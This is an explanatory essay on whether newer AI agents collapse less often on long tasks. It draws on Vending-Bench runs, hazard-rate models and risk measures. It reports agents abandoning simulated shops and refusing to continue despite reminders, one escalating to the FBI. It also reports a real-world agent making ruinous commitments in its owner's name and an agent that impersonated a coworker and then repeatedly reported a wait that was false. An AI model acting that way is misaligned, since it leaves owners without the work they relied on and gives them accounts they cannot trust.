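# Do newer AI models collapse less often on long tasks, or only score higher on average?

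## How a simulated business run records a collapse

Since early 2025, researchers have tested AI systems by having them run a small simulated business for months of simulated time. The system orders stock, sets prices and pays bills, and the researchers measure how much money it has at the end. Newer models tend to finish with far more than older ones. In some runs, though, the system stops doing the job partway through, or wrecks the business, and never gets back to work. Such a run is a collapse, and the collapse rate is the probability that a run of a stated length ends in one. Newer models may collapse less often, or they may only earn more in the runs that go well. Either change would raise the average, so the average alone can't show which one occurred.

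The systems in these tests are agents. A language model only produces text, so an agent combines it with a program, the harness, that turns some of that text into actions. The harness gives the model a list of tools (send an email, check the bank balance, search the web), runs whichever one the model selects, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. This loop can repeat thousands of times. The harness also trims old text when the conversation gets too long. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, and a new harness can change the score even when the model stays the same.

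A run is one attempt at the task, from the starting state to the end or an early stop. Anthropic calls this a trial, and separates its transcript (everything the model wrote and every tool result) from its outcome (the state of the environment afterwards). A bank balance is an outcome, but most of the evidence of a collapse is in the transcript. Two runs of the same model from the same starting state can end very differently, so testers do several and average the results.

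### Vending-Bench in February 2025

The best-known test of this kind is Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in February 2025. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Axel Backlund says he and his co-founder, Lukas Petersson, wanted the simplest business an agent could run and chose a vending machine. *AutoVend* (2026) also lists simulated online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket that others have built since.

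The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep the machine at its location. It finds suppliers with a search engine and orders from them by email, and the goods arrive in storage some days later. It has to instruct a sub-agent, a second AI system that stands in for an on-site worker, to load the products and collect the cash. Simulated customers then decide whether to buy based on things like the price and the day of the week. The clock moves only when the agent uses a tool, and one of the tools skips to the next morning. If the agent replies without using a tool, the harness sends a fixed reminder to continue the mission.

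This work is easy for an hour but difficult to keep up over a run of up to 2,000 messages, during which a model processes more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). The harness keeps only the latest 30,000 tokens in the model's view, and the agent has a scratchpad and other note-taking tools for anything older. A run stops early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which includes cash, money still in the machine, and the value of unsold stock.

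Andon Labs gave each model five runs. One person also did the task once, for comparison.

| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (a single run) | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Developers have replaced all three models several times since these runs, and later models' worst runs on the same benchmark look quite different. But the table already shows the pattern that makes the question hard. Sonnet's average was more than two and a half times the human's result, yet its worst run lost money. The human did only one run, so that row has no spread. When asked afterwards, the person thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however many times they tried, which is plausible but untested.

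The transcript of Sonnet's worst run, listed in the right-hand column, shows the most complete breakdown that Andon Labs described. Yet the run lost only $24, as it might have in a slow month, and finished with more money than o3-mini's worst run or GPT-4o's average.

### One collapse, step by step

The collapse began when the Sonnet agent treated an order as delivered too early. The supplier's confirmation had given an expected arrival date, and on the morning of that date the agent told the sub-agent to load the machine. But goods can arrive later in the day. Storage was empty, and the sub-agent reported an error.

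The agent looked for a larger problem, where a person would have checked again in the afternoon or waited for the supplier's next email. It had also misread the rules. It wrote as though the business would fail after ten days without sales, but the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee. With $476, it could have paid the fee for another 238 days. It searched for a support team, which the simulation did not have, and then declared the business closed.

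The simulation has no procedure for closing a business, so it kept deducting the $2 fee from the account. The agent treated this as theft. At message 311, it sent an emergency email about unauthorised charges made after the business was terminated. At message 359, it escalated the matter to the FBI's cyber crimes division. Nobody had programmed the FBI to answer, and Petersson says in the Latent Space interview that the agent's messages became more existential and used more and more capital letters because it got no reply.

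By message 391 the agent was refusing to go on. It answered the harness's routine reminder by writing that the business was dead and that the FBI now had its assets. Later replies were written as a federal crime database entry listing $24 in stolen funds, then a notice that the laws of physics made the business impossible, and then a bracketed stage direction announcing complete silence. The harness kept sending reminders until the log ended at message 1,076 with an empty reply.

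The $24 is twelve daily fees. Subtracting it from $500 leaves $476, Sonnet's worst result in the table, so that result almost certainly comes from this run. The loss is small because the clock stops when the agent uses no tools, so no more fees are charged. An agent that gives up earlier and more completely therefore keeps more of its starting money.

Other models made the same first mistake but then failed in different ways. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent also assumed that goods in transit had been delivered, and spent a while trying to reach someone who could fix the problem. Then it stopped producing valid tool calls. It wrote that it was advancing to the next day and named the right tool, but didn't call it in a format the harness could execute. The harness sent its reminder, the model wrote nearly the same sentence again, and this continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.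 A Gemini 1.5 Pro agent wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting balance. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent checked its inventory once, just before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then emailed him daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second, while the fee used up its money.

One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent recovered after announcing at message 245 that its business had failed. Some 700 messages later, it was still answering the reminders with pleas for something to do and offering to write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. Around message 1,000, it began telling its own story in the third person. In the story, the character listlessly opens an email and notices that the supplier sent it after the agent's failed attempt to restock, which meant the goods had been there all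 along. The agent asked the sub-agent to load the machine again. This time it worked, and the agent made some sales.

### Was a full memory the cause?

Andon Labs concluded that growing input could not fully explain the collapses. Models often get worse as their input gets longer, and the 30,000-token memory window filled up after some weeks of simulated time. For each of nine models, Andon Labs compared the average day on which the window filled up with the average day on which sales stopped. These were days 51 and 102 for Sonnet, and days 52 and 86 for o3-mini. Haiku's sales stopped on day 8 on average, more than three weeks before its window was full. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two averages was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

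That correlation is weak evidence because it rests on nine points, one of which is very unusual. Gemini 2.0 Pro took 111 days to fill its memory but stopped selling on day 25. Without that model, the correlation across the other eight rises to about 0.81. Even the higher figure does little to support the memory theory, because both columns count simulated days. A model that uses few messages per day will tend to have high values in both, whatever makes it fail. A proper test would need the timings of individual runs.

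The more direct observations are better evidence. On average, Sonnet kept selling for about fifty days after its memory filled. All of these models could accept at least 100,000 tokens, so a 30,000-token window was far below their limits. Andon Labs also tested one model, GPT-4o mini, with windows of 10,000 and 60,000 tokens. The model did worse with more memory, but its performance decayed even with the smallest window.

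Backlund has since said, in the Latent Space interview, that the main takeaway from the first benchmark was that "very filled up context windows" "sort of" crashed the models. This is hard to reconcile with the published finding, especially as he and Petersson had just explained that the window stayed at a constant size. The contents of the window may matter more than how full it is. By message 400, the Sonnet agent was rereading many of its own emergency emails and refusals. One of the interviewers similarly suggests that a model that tries to quit and then sees the charge again thirty times will be thrown into chaos by the repetition.

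Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested that idea more cleanly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers in the chat history so that a chosen share were wrong. Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at the hundredth turn than at the start, so length does some harm by itself. With more planted errors, accuracy fell further. This happened with larger models too, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were not affected by their earlier mistakes. That is a reason to expect newer agents to sustain their performance better on long tasks, but adding numbers is very different from running a shop, and o3-mini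 was already a reasoning model when it spent 1,300 messages failing to call a tool.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long attempt to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from a first error. This is weaker support because the tasks were synthetic, most of the nine models were small or old, and in at least one task a single wrong step spoils every later one, so the design limits recovery. In the vending simulation, the first mistake did no harm, and waiting a day would have repaired it. Mittal also found that shortening the visible history made accuracy decay more steeply, the opposite of what Andon Labs saw with GPT-4o mini. Nobody has settled why these runs fail, so the collapse rate has to be measured without knowing the cause.

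### Collapse, bankruptcy and a poor result

Bankruptcy is the easiest of the three to detect because the benchmark declares it after ten consecutive days without money for the fee. It is one kind of collapse, since the agent cannot bring the business back. But this test misses the FBI run, where the agent had stopped but still had $476. It also misses the run where the o3-mini agent wrote out its tool calls in prose, because that agent wasn't bankrupt either.

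Backlund says that newer models "now survive the full year all the time" in the successor, Vending-Bench 2, which runs for a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. If surviving means reaching the last day without going bankrupt, an agent could survive despite having abandoned the work months earlier.

A run can produce a poor result without collapsing. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human did, but at prices too low to make much money. While it did this, it was only running the shop badly. An owner can correct a bad pricing policy, but no instruction about prices would have helped the agent that had handed its assets to the FBI.

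Final net worth is a poor way to distinguish an agent that ran its shop timidly from one that abandoned it, since either run could end at $450. *AutoVend* makes the same point more generally, that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. To tell the two runs apart, a person or a program has to go through the transcript.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, propose a way to automate part of this. They use the word "meltdown" for the point at which an agent goes from coherent progress, even if it is mistaken, to incoherent behaviour such as looping, contradicting what it saw earlier or inventing tool results. To find that point they look at the agent's last five tool calls and compute the entropy, a measure of how scattered the calls are:

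H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. Five calls to the same tool give an entropy of 0, and five calls to five different tools give the maximum, about 1.61 with natural logarithms. Their detector reports a meltdown when H is above a threshold and has also risen sharply within the last few steps.

This should catch an agent that acts erratically, but it would miss several of the failures above. An agent that emails the same supplier every day has low entropy, and one that makes no tool calls provides no data for the formula. The detector therefore misses some of the looping that Khanal and colleagues include in their description of a meltdown. A meltdown is also a pattern of behaviour, so it can occur in a run that doesn't count as a collapse, which is defined here by how the run turned out. The Gemini 2.0 Flash agent had a severe meltdown, but its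 run was not a collapse because the agent went back to selling.

If the harness had stopped that run at message 1,000, it would have counted as a collapse. A collapse rate therefore means little without the length of the run, since a longer run gives the model more time both to recover and to fail.

### How the average can rise while the collapse rate stands still

Suppose that two of Sonnet's five runs in February 2025 collapsed, each ending at $476, and the other three did not. For all five to average $2,218, those three must have averaged about $3,379. The $476 and the $2,218 come from the published table, but the split into two and three is an assumption made for illustration, not actual run data.

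Suppose a newer model doubles the older model's average result in runs where it keeps working, but is just as likely to stop. Its three good runs would average about $6,759, its two collapses would still end at $476, and its overall average would be about $4,245. A leaderboard would show a 91% improvement. But an owner who left the model alone with a shop would still face a 40% chance that it would abandon the business.

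A second imaginary model earns no more than the old one in its good runs but collapses half as often.

| | Runs that collapse | Average of the other runs | Overall average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 of 5 | $3,379 | $2,218 | $476 |
| Better at the business | 2 of 5 | $6,759 | $4,245 | $476 |
| Collapses half as often | 1 of 5 | $3,379 | $2,799 | $476 |

The model that became more dependable gains about $580, and the one that did not gains about $2,030. The general relation is

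average = c × L + (1 − c) × W

where c is the share of runs that collapse, L is what those runs are worth on average and W is what the others are worth. Bringing c all the way down to zero can only lift the average as far as W, here $3,379. W itself has no upper limit, since a vending machine score is an amount of money and not a percentage. Once models start earning many times what their predecessors did, nearly all of the rise has to come from W, and the average carries very little information about c.

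In the original results, four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within days without making a sale. The fifth did well enough to raise the model's average above the $500 starting balance.

The worst run can show that a collapse happened at least once, if somebody has read the transcript, but it can't show how often collapses happen. It is $476 in every row of the table, and it would still be $476 if four of the five runs had collapsed. Five runs are also very few from which to estimate a rate.

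## Why the collapse rate matters more than the average when nobody is watching

When an agent collapses, its owner loses money until somebody steps in. Suppose a shop loses $100 a day once its agent has stopped doing the job. If a person checks on the agent every week, a collapse will have lasted three and a half days on average when they find it, and cost $350. If nobody checks until the end of the year, it will have lasted about six months on average and cost about $18,000. The difference comes entirely from how often someone checks, since the agent is equally likely to collapse in both cases.

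AI agents have also run the vending business with real money and human supervisors. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven physical machines in company offices, where agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers while staff followed most of the conversations. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck during a "Happy Hour" when everything cost $1. When someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled orders. In another case, a human reviewer blocked an email to MIT about licensing its algorithms.

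None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even with this help. When staff were slow to handle some refunds, one agent began writing about a nuclear payment apocalypse, much as the simulated Sonnet agent had escalated when the FBI didn't reply.

A supervisor matters less if agents catch their own mistakes, but in one set of failed runs, agents rarely acted on evidence of an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering research questions. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The first fault typically came 18% of the way through the run and the visible failure much later, so a person reading along would often have had time to intervene. Because all of these runs failed, they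 can't show how often agents do correct themselves.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor could have ended the run after a few of those turns.

### The price of a rare loss

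Suppose that agent A earns $4,000 a year but has a 2% chance of a collapse that costs L dollars. Agent B earns only $2,000, with a 0.2% chance of the same loss. If a collapse also wipes out the year's earnings, the expected results are:

A: 0.98 × 4,000 − 0.02 × L = 3,920 − 0.02L

B: 0.998 × 2,000 − 0.002 × L = 1,996 − 0.002L

These are equal when L is 1,924 / 0.018, or about $107,000. B is the better choice only if the loss is larger than that. If the loss is $500, the amount a Vending-Bench agent starts with, A makes over $1,900 more than B. If it is $200,000, A loses $80 a year on average, while B makes about $1,600.

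An agent running a vending machine could lose $107,000. The Happy Hour agent had about $1,000 in its account when it promised goods costing more than four times the $107,000 threshold. Its owner might never have had to honour those promises, but the episode suggests that L depends less on the size of the business than on what the agent can commit to in the owner's name. Supervision lowers L, so the ranking of two agents can reverse when nobody is checking them.

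A collapsed run in the simulation loses at most the starting money, so the benchmark average counts it as a small loss even if the same behaviour would ruin a real firm.

Expected value also assumes that the owner can survive the loss. If L is $60,000, A's expected value is still about $800 a year higher. An owner with only $50,000 might reasonably give up the $800, since A is ten times as likely to bankrupt them.

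### Averaging only the worst runs

Expected shortfall can measure this by averaging the results over a given worst share of runs, such as the worst 5%. Finance has long used it under the name conditional value-at-risk. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes it alongside value-at-risk, which is the result at the cutoff for that worst share.

Take a loss of $20,000 and imagine 1,000 one-year runs of each agent, with collapses at exactly the expected rate. The worst 5% is 50 runs. For A, those are 20 collapses and 30 ordinary years:

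(20 × −20,000 + 30 × 4,000) / 50 = −$5,600

B has only 2 collapses among its worst 50 runs, so its expected shortfall is a profit of $1,120.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $3,520 | $1,956 |
| Result at the 5% mark | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | −$5,600 | $1,120 |
| Worst run | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |

A looks better by the first two measures, and their worst runs are the same. Value-at-risk misses the collapses because they make up only 2% of A's runs, so the 5% mark falls among the ordinary years. Expected shortfall includes them, but the figure depends heavily on the share of worst runs it averages. Over the worst 1%, it is −$20,000 for A and −$2,400 for B.

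*Agentic Trading* points out that such measures assume the distribution of results stays the same over time. That is a strong assumption for an owner whose AI provider replaces the model every few months.

### A hundred shops

An owner with many shops will see rare events more often. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of collapsing in a year, and they fail independently, the chance of at least one collapse is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. To bring that down to 5%, each agent would need a collapse rate of about 1 in 2,000, and verifying that rate would take thousands of test runs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a larger example. If one request in a hundred million makes a model misbehave, a test of a million requests will probably miss it, but ten billion requests from real users will trigger the misbehavior about a hundred times.

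Shops that all use the same model probably don't collapse independently. If every supplier worded its delivery emails in the way that confused Sonnet, all 100 copies of the model might misread them. In the extreme case, either every copy collapses or none does. The chance of any collapse in a year then falls from 63% to 1%, but if one happens, the owner loses all 100 shops. If the agents were independent, the chance of even five collapses in a year would be only about 0.3%. The expected number of collapses is one per year either way, so an owner can't tell from the average which situation they are in.

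There is some evidence that copies do fail together. METR, a research organisation, has AI agents attempt the same tasks repeatedly. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of these attempts, which found that a model's runs at a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. This is a good guide to copies that face the same situation, but copies running shops with different suppliers and customers would probably succeed or fail together less often.

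### A longer run

Running one agent for longer also gives a rare collapse more chances to happen. If the agent has a constant probability h of collapsing at each step, its probability of completing T steps without a collapse is (1 − h)^T. At 0.1% a day, the chance of collapse is 3% over a month and 31% over a year.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant hazard roughly explains METR's results, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, and reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Under a constant hazard, that length is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour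 task. Ord suggested that this happens because long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can make the whole task fail, and because agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Under this model, an agent succeeds with probability p on tasks that are ln(p) / ln(0.5) times as long as its half-life. That is about a third of the half-life for 80% reliability and about a seventieth for 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had a half-life of 59 minutes. The formula therefore gives 19 minutes at 80% reliability and only 51 seconds at 99%. METR measured 15 minutes at 80%.

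Ord called the evidence merely suggestive and noted that people didn't follow the same curve. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate at twelve hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. An agent can also fail without collapsing, by working steadily to the end and handing in a wrong answer. Ord's model describes how failures of any kind accumulate with task length, so collapses alone could follow a different curve.

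Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested whether errors compound in this way by running models on chains of up to 20 dependent software jobs and on each job alone. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single jobs. If the jobs failed independently, it would pass about 35% of 20-job chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, since a chain could pass even if the agent had skipped earlier steps that the final answer didn't depend on. Wan and colleagues think the rest reflects correlation: a model that succeeds at the early jobs in a simulated environment tends to succeed at the later ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, accordingly treats independent errors as a useful baseline rather than a law. In the alternative it describes, which is no less severe, runs tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong.

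### Does the danger grow or shrink as a run goes on?

Mittal's September 2026 study found that accuracy per step fell within an attempt, and Mittal takes this as evidence that the hazard rises as an attempt continues. The study analysed 10,664 attempts at four kinds of task: keeping account balances, tracking a variable, editing a string, and following a hidden chain of links with a tool. The tasks ran from 2 to 32 steps. However, a geometric decline, which a constant hazard produces, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. On the chain task, seven of the nine models always succeeded over 2 steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time over 16.

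That doesn't follow, because a hazard is calculated only from attempts that have not yet gone wrong, while Mittal's accuracy figures include all attempts. Suppose every step has a 5% chance of introducing an error, and an error makes every later step wrong. Only 60% of attempts would still be correct at step 10, and 36% at step 20, although the hazard never changed. Since agents in the study rarely recovered from a first error, accuracy was bound to decline somewhat in this way. The study's projections are also hard to accept. Mittal says they apply the geometric formula to an average reliability of 0.61 per step, and reports 42% success over 8 steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

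Sinha and colleagues have better evidence of a rising hazard, though only for adding numbers. In their running-total experiment, accuracy fell even after an error-free history, which is the condition the definition of hazard requires. They also scored each update separately, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

METR's data seemed to point the other way. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

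S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, λ sets the timescale, and κ determines whether the hazard stays constant (κ = 1), falls (κ < 1) or rises (κ > 1) over time. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard.

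An agent whose hazard falls during a task does better on long tasks, but worse on short ones, than an agent with a constant hazard and the same 50% success length. If that length is one hour and κ is 0.6, the chance of success on a two-hour task would be 35% instead of the 25% under a constant hazard, but the task length at which the agent reaches 99% reliability would shrink from 52 seconds to about 3. Hamilton also found that the Weibull curve fits the data no better than the curve METR uses. Ord notes that the two curves' estimates of the 99% length differ by a factor of twenty, and he calls such estimates "deeply uncertain".

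Zhao argues that METR's curve cannot show a falling hazard, because it mixes easy and hard tasks. The same thing would happen with shops. Suppose half have a hazard of 1% a day and the other half 0.1%. The average starts at 0.55%. After 200 days, most of the risky shops have collapsed and most of the safe ones remain, so the average has dropped to about 0.23%, although no shop has become safer.

Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, two independent runs of a task are as likely to both succeed as one run of an equally difficult task twice as long. If the hazard rises within a task, the single longer run is less likely to succeed. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. In the older of two data releases, all five leading models showed signs of a rising hazard.

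This evidence is weaker than it sounds. In the newer release, only three of the five leading models that Zhao could check in the same way showed this sign of deterioration, and it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only the tasks METR had timed people on. The method also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued. If long tasks are harder per minute, the same pattern would appear even if models did not deteriorate during a run.

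The hazard could therefore rise or fall over time, so an owner can't safely use a short trial to predict collapses over a year. Suppose 1% of agents collapse in their first month. About 4% would collapse within the year if the hazard falls (κ = 0.6), 11% if it stays constant, and 34% if it rises (κ = 1.5).

Recovery from errors could matter more than any of this. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed, using numbers chosen for illustration. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. A supervisor who reads the log can help a run recover, so removing the supervisor may raise the collapse rate as well as make each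 collapse more damaging.

### When the average is the right guide

There is a strong case for going by the average when the agent cannot lose much. In the earlier Vending-Bench example, one imaginary model averaged $4,245 but abandoned 40% of its runs, while the other averaged $2,799 and abandoned 20%. If every agent gets $500 and cannot borrow, sign contracts or damage anything else, an owner of many shops should choose the first model and not pay for extra reliability, because the first model's average already includes the full cost of its failed runs.

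If the agent can make promises, as the Happy Hour agent did, the cap has to cover everything the agent can commit the owner to, not only the account.

Easy restarts support the same side, provided that something detects the failure. Whether regular restarts help a working agent depends on whether the hazard rises or falls during a run, which is unsettled. At the 1% monthly rate above, twelve separate one-month runs have an 11% chance of at least one collapse in a year, compared with 34% for a single year-long run if the hazard rises and 4% if it falls.

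Restarting is harder when the agent has already acted on the world. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. They also cite a test in which agents that retried after losing a confirmation message duplicated their earlier action 53% of the time. In a shop, that could mean paying a supplier twice. In another test they cite, giving every action a unique identifier cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%.

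Insurance can turn a rare loss into a regular cost. With a loss of $20,000, a premium that only covered expected claims would be $400 a year for agent A and $40 for agent B, and A would still be the better buy. But the insurer has to know the collapse rate to set that premium. At a loss of $200,000, A's premium would be $4,000, which would use up everything it earned. The insurer also needs claims to arrive at different times. If it covers thousands of copies of the same model, one bad update could cause all the claims at once.

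An owner can go by the average if somebody would soon notice a failed run and the owner could absorb the largest loss the agent can cause, including the loss from many copies failing at once. A small shop with a fixed budget and a weekly visit meets those conditions, but an agent that can order on credit for a year without review does not. In that case, a few thousand dollars of extra average profit is poor compensation for even a 2% chance of collapse. Princeton researchers have similarly argued that people should demand more reliability from an agent as its autonomy increases.

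## The case that the worst runs have improved along with the average

The worst runs improved on the original Vending-Bench, which matters to owners who can't watch their agents. Andon Labs ran each model five times and kept adding models to the public leaderboard until November 2025. It first ranked models by their average result and later switched to their worst. In *Autonomous Organizations*, a mid-2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson says that it is more telling to know about really bad failures.

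These are eight models from the final leaderboard, in order of release:

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Worst run ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0.21 |
| o3 | $1,843 | $569 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | $2,077 | $1,250 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4 | $4,694 | $3,333 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | $3,579 | $2,690 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $2,465 | $1,095 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.1 | $2,380 | $1,425 | 0.60 |
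| Gemini 3 Pro | $4,388 | $3,770 | 0.86 |

Between the first row and the last, the average roughly doubled and the worst result rose almost eightfold. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, quotes Andon Labs as writing in February 2026, about the progress since its first tests, that most AIs used to be terrible at staying coherent for long periods, but "the best models don't struggle with this anymore".

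The most useful comparison in the table is between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 averaged $141 less, but its worst run ended with $1,250 instead of $476. That is what one would expect from a model that fails less often but is no better at running a shop. Similarly, GPT-5.1 averaged only 7% more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its worst run ended with three times as much. Five runs can easily miss a rare collapse, but a higher average can't explain either result.

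In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. The other two must have ended between $476, the minimum, and the $500 the agent started with. The three profitable runs therefore averaged about $3,375, so the two-and-three split imagined earlier was close to what happened. One of the two failures was the run that ended with emails to the FBI. In what was probably the other, sales were poor because the agent hadn't understood how to stock the machine, but it blamed the location. It then looked into permits for a new site and set up meetings with vendors about other kinds of business.

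All seven newer models in the table have minimums above $500, so all 35 of their runs made money. Gemini 3 Pro's worst run beat the average of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profitable runs.

The number of items sold is better evidence than money, because an agent that gives up in the first week keeps most of its $500 but sells nothing. The fewest items Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold in any run was 0. The fewest Gemini 3 Pro sold was 3,165, about twice Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average.

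### Why one repair can lift both figures

Most of the early collapses began with the same mistake about a delivery, and an agent that checks the storage again later in the day avoids the collapse. That check should raise both the average and the minimum, so the fact that they rose together doesn't mean the minimum was only following the average.

This habit saves the business in a run that would otherwise have collapsed, which raises the minimum and also raises the average by a lot. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two failed runs had gone like its other three, its average would have been about $3,375 instead of $2,218, without the agent learning anything new about prices or suppliers. That increase is a little over half of the distance to Gemini 3 Pro's average.

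The same habit should also help in runs that were never in danger. In its most valuable run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often ordered new products when the machine ran low, even though there was already stock in storage. Keeping better track of storage would have left less money tied up in goods that customers couldn't buy yet.

A model can also make the original mistake and then recover. Backlund says in the podcast that most models stick to one course of action, but Grok 4 was good at backing up and trying something else, such as when a supplier hadn't delivered what it should have. The early agents rarely managed to do this.

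Petersson's account of the newer runs fits this explanation. He recalls that Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 were profitable in all five attempts and had no spectacular failures, and he calls greater reliability the key difference from the earlier models. He was speaking from memory before the last few models in the table came out. Still, he describes how the agents behaved, which can't be judged from net worth alone.

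### Fewer collapses, or later ones?

A minimum well above $500 doesn't rule out a collapse. Once an agent has made $1,000, it can abandon the shop and lose only $2 a day, or nothing if it stops using tools, which also stops the clock. Something like this happened with o3-mini in the first tests, where its average net worth rose, levelled off and then fell as sales dwindled and the fees continued. So the minimum could rise because agents give up later, even if they give up just as often.

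There is good evidence that even Grok 4's worst run kept selling almost to the end. In a news report on an earlier state of the leaderboard, Mordi writes that Grok 4 kept selling for an average of 324 days, or 99.5% of its run, compared with 102 days and 82.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because no run can exceed 100%, five runs can average 99.5% only if the lowest reached at least 97.5%. In a run of typical length, that leaves at most about eight days at the end without sales.

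This measure would not detect an agent that stopped using tools altogether, because its sales and its clock would stop on the same day. But if any Grok 4 run ended that way, the business was already worth at least $3,333.

Mordi reports that two other models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lagged in both net worth and how long they kept selling. Some of their runs may have made a profit and then stopped selling, which would count as a collapse despite a respectable final balance.

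The message limit may help explain Grok 4's 324 days. Each run is limited to 2,000 messages, so an agent that uses fewer messages a day has more days to sell things. Grok 4 often used the tool that skips to the next morning, and Petersson thinks its best runs covered perhaps three times as much simulated time as a result, although nobody had told the agent about the limit.

Excluding the $500 that everyone starts with, Grok 4 made about $13 a day and the human about $5. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, suggested that the two were about equally profitable per day, but he was comparing final net worth, which includes the $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made roughly $14 a day, so Grok 4's whole lead over it came from keeping the shop open for longer.

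The extra days make Grok 4's average less impressive as a measure of business skill, and they must also account for some of the rise in its worst result. But they strengthen the case that reliability has improved, because Grok 4 had more than twice as many days in which something could go wrong. Petersson agreed that earnings per day might be the more interesting figure and said Andon Labs should perhaps add a column for it.

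However, Backlund says that Grok 4's net worth levelled off and fell somewhat towards the end of the run. The agent was still making sales then, so it seems more likely that the shop was doing badly than that the agent had abandoned it. The decline suggests that performance still decays over a long run, even in a model that finishes.

### Where the table flatters the newer models

A high ratio in the last column can mean that none of a model's runs went very well. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also on the leaderboard, has a ratio of 0.88, higher than any model in the table, but its average was only $789. In the original results, GPT-4o had a ratio of 0.79, slightly higher than GPT-5's, with an average of $335. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and minimum were both $273.70, a ratio of 1, probably because the published figures cover only one run.

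A high ratio is therefore good news only when the average is also high. Backlund and Petersson used a similar standard in 2025, when they wrote that they would consider the benchmark saturated once models combined high net worth with low variance between runs. Gemini 3 Pro comes closest to meeting it, followed by GPT-5 and Grok 4.

Progress has also been uneven. The worst result rose with each of the first four models in the table, but the next three all had lower minimums than Grok 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged $388 more than Claude Opus 4, but its worst run was $155 lower. GPT-5.1 had a lower average than GPT-5, and its worst run was worth only about half as much. Over the whole period, the minimum still rose for each company with more than one model in the table. OpenAI's went from $569 with o3 to $1,425 with GPT-5.1, Anthropic's from $476 to $1,095, and Google's from a little under $700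 with Gemini 2.5 Pro to $3,770.

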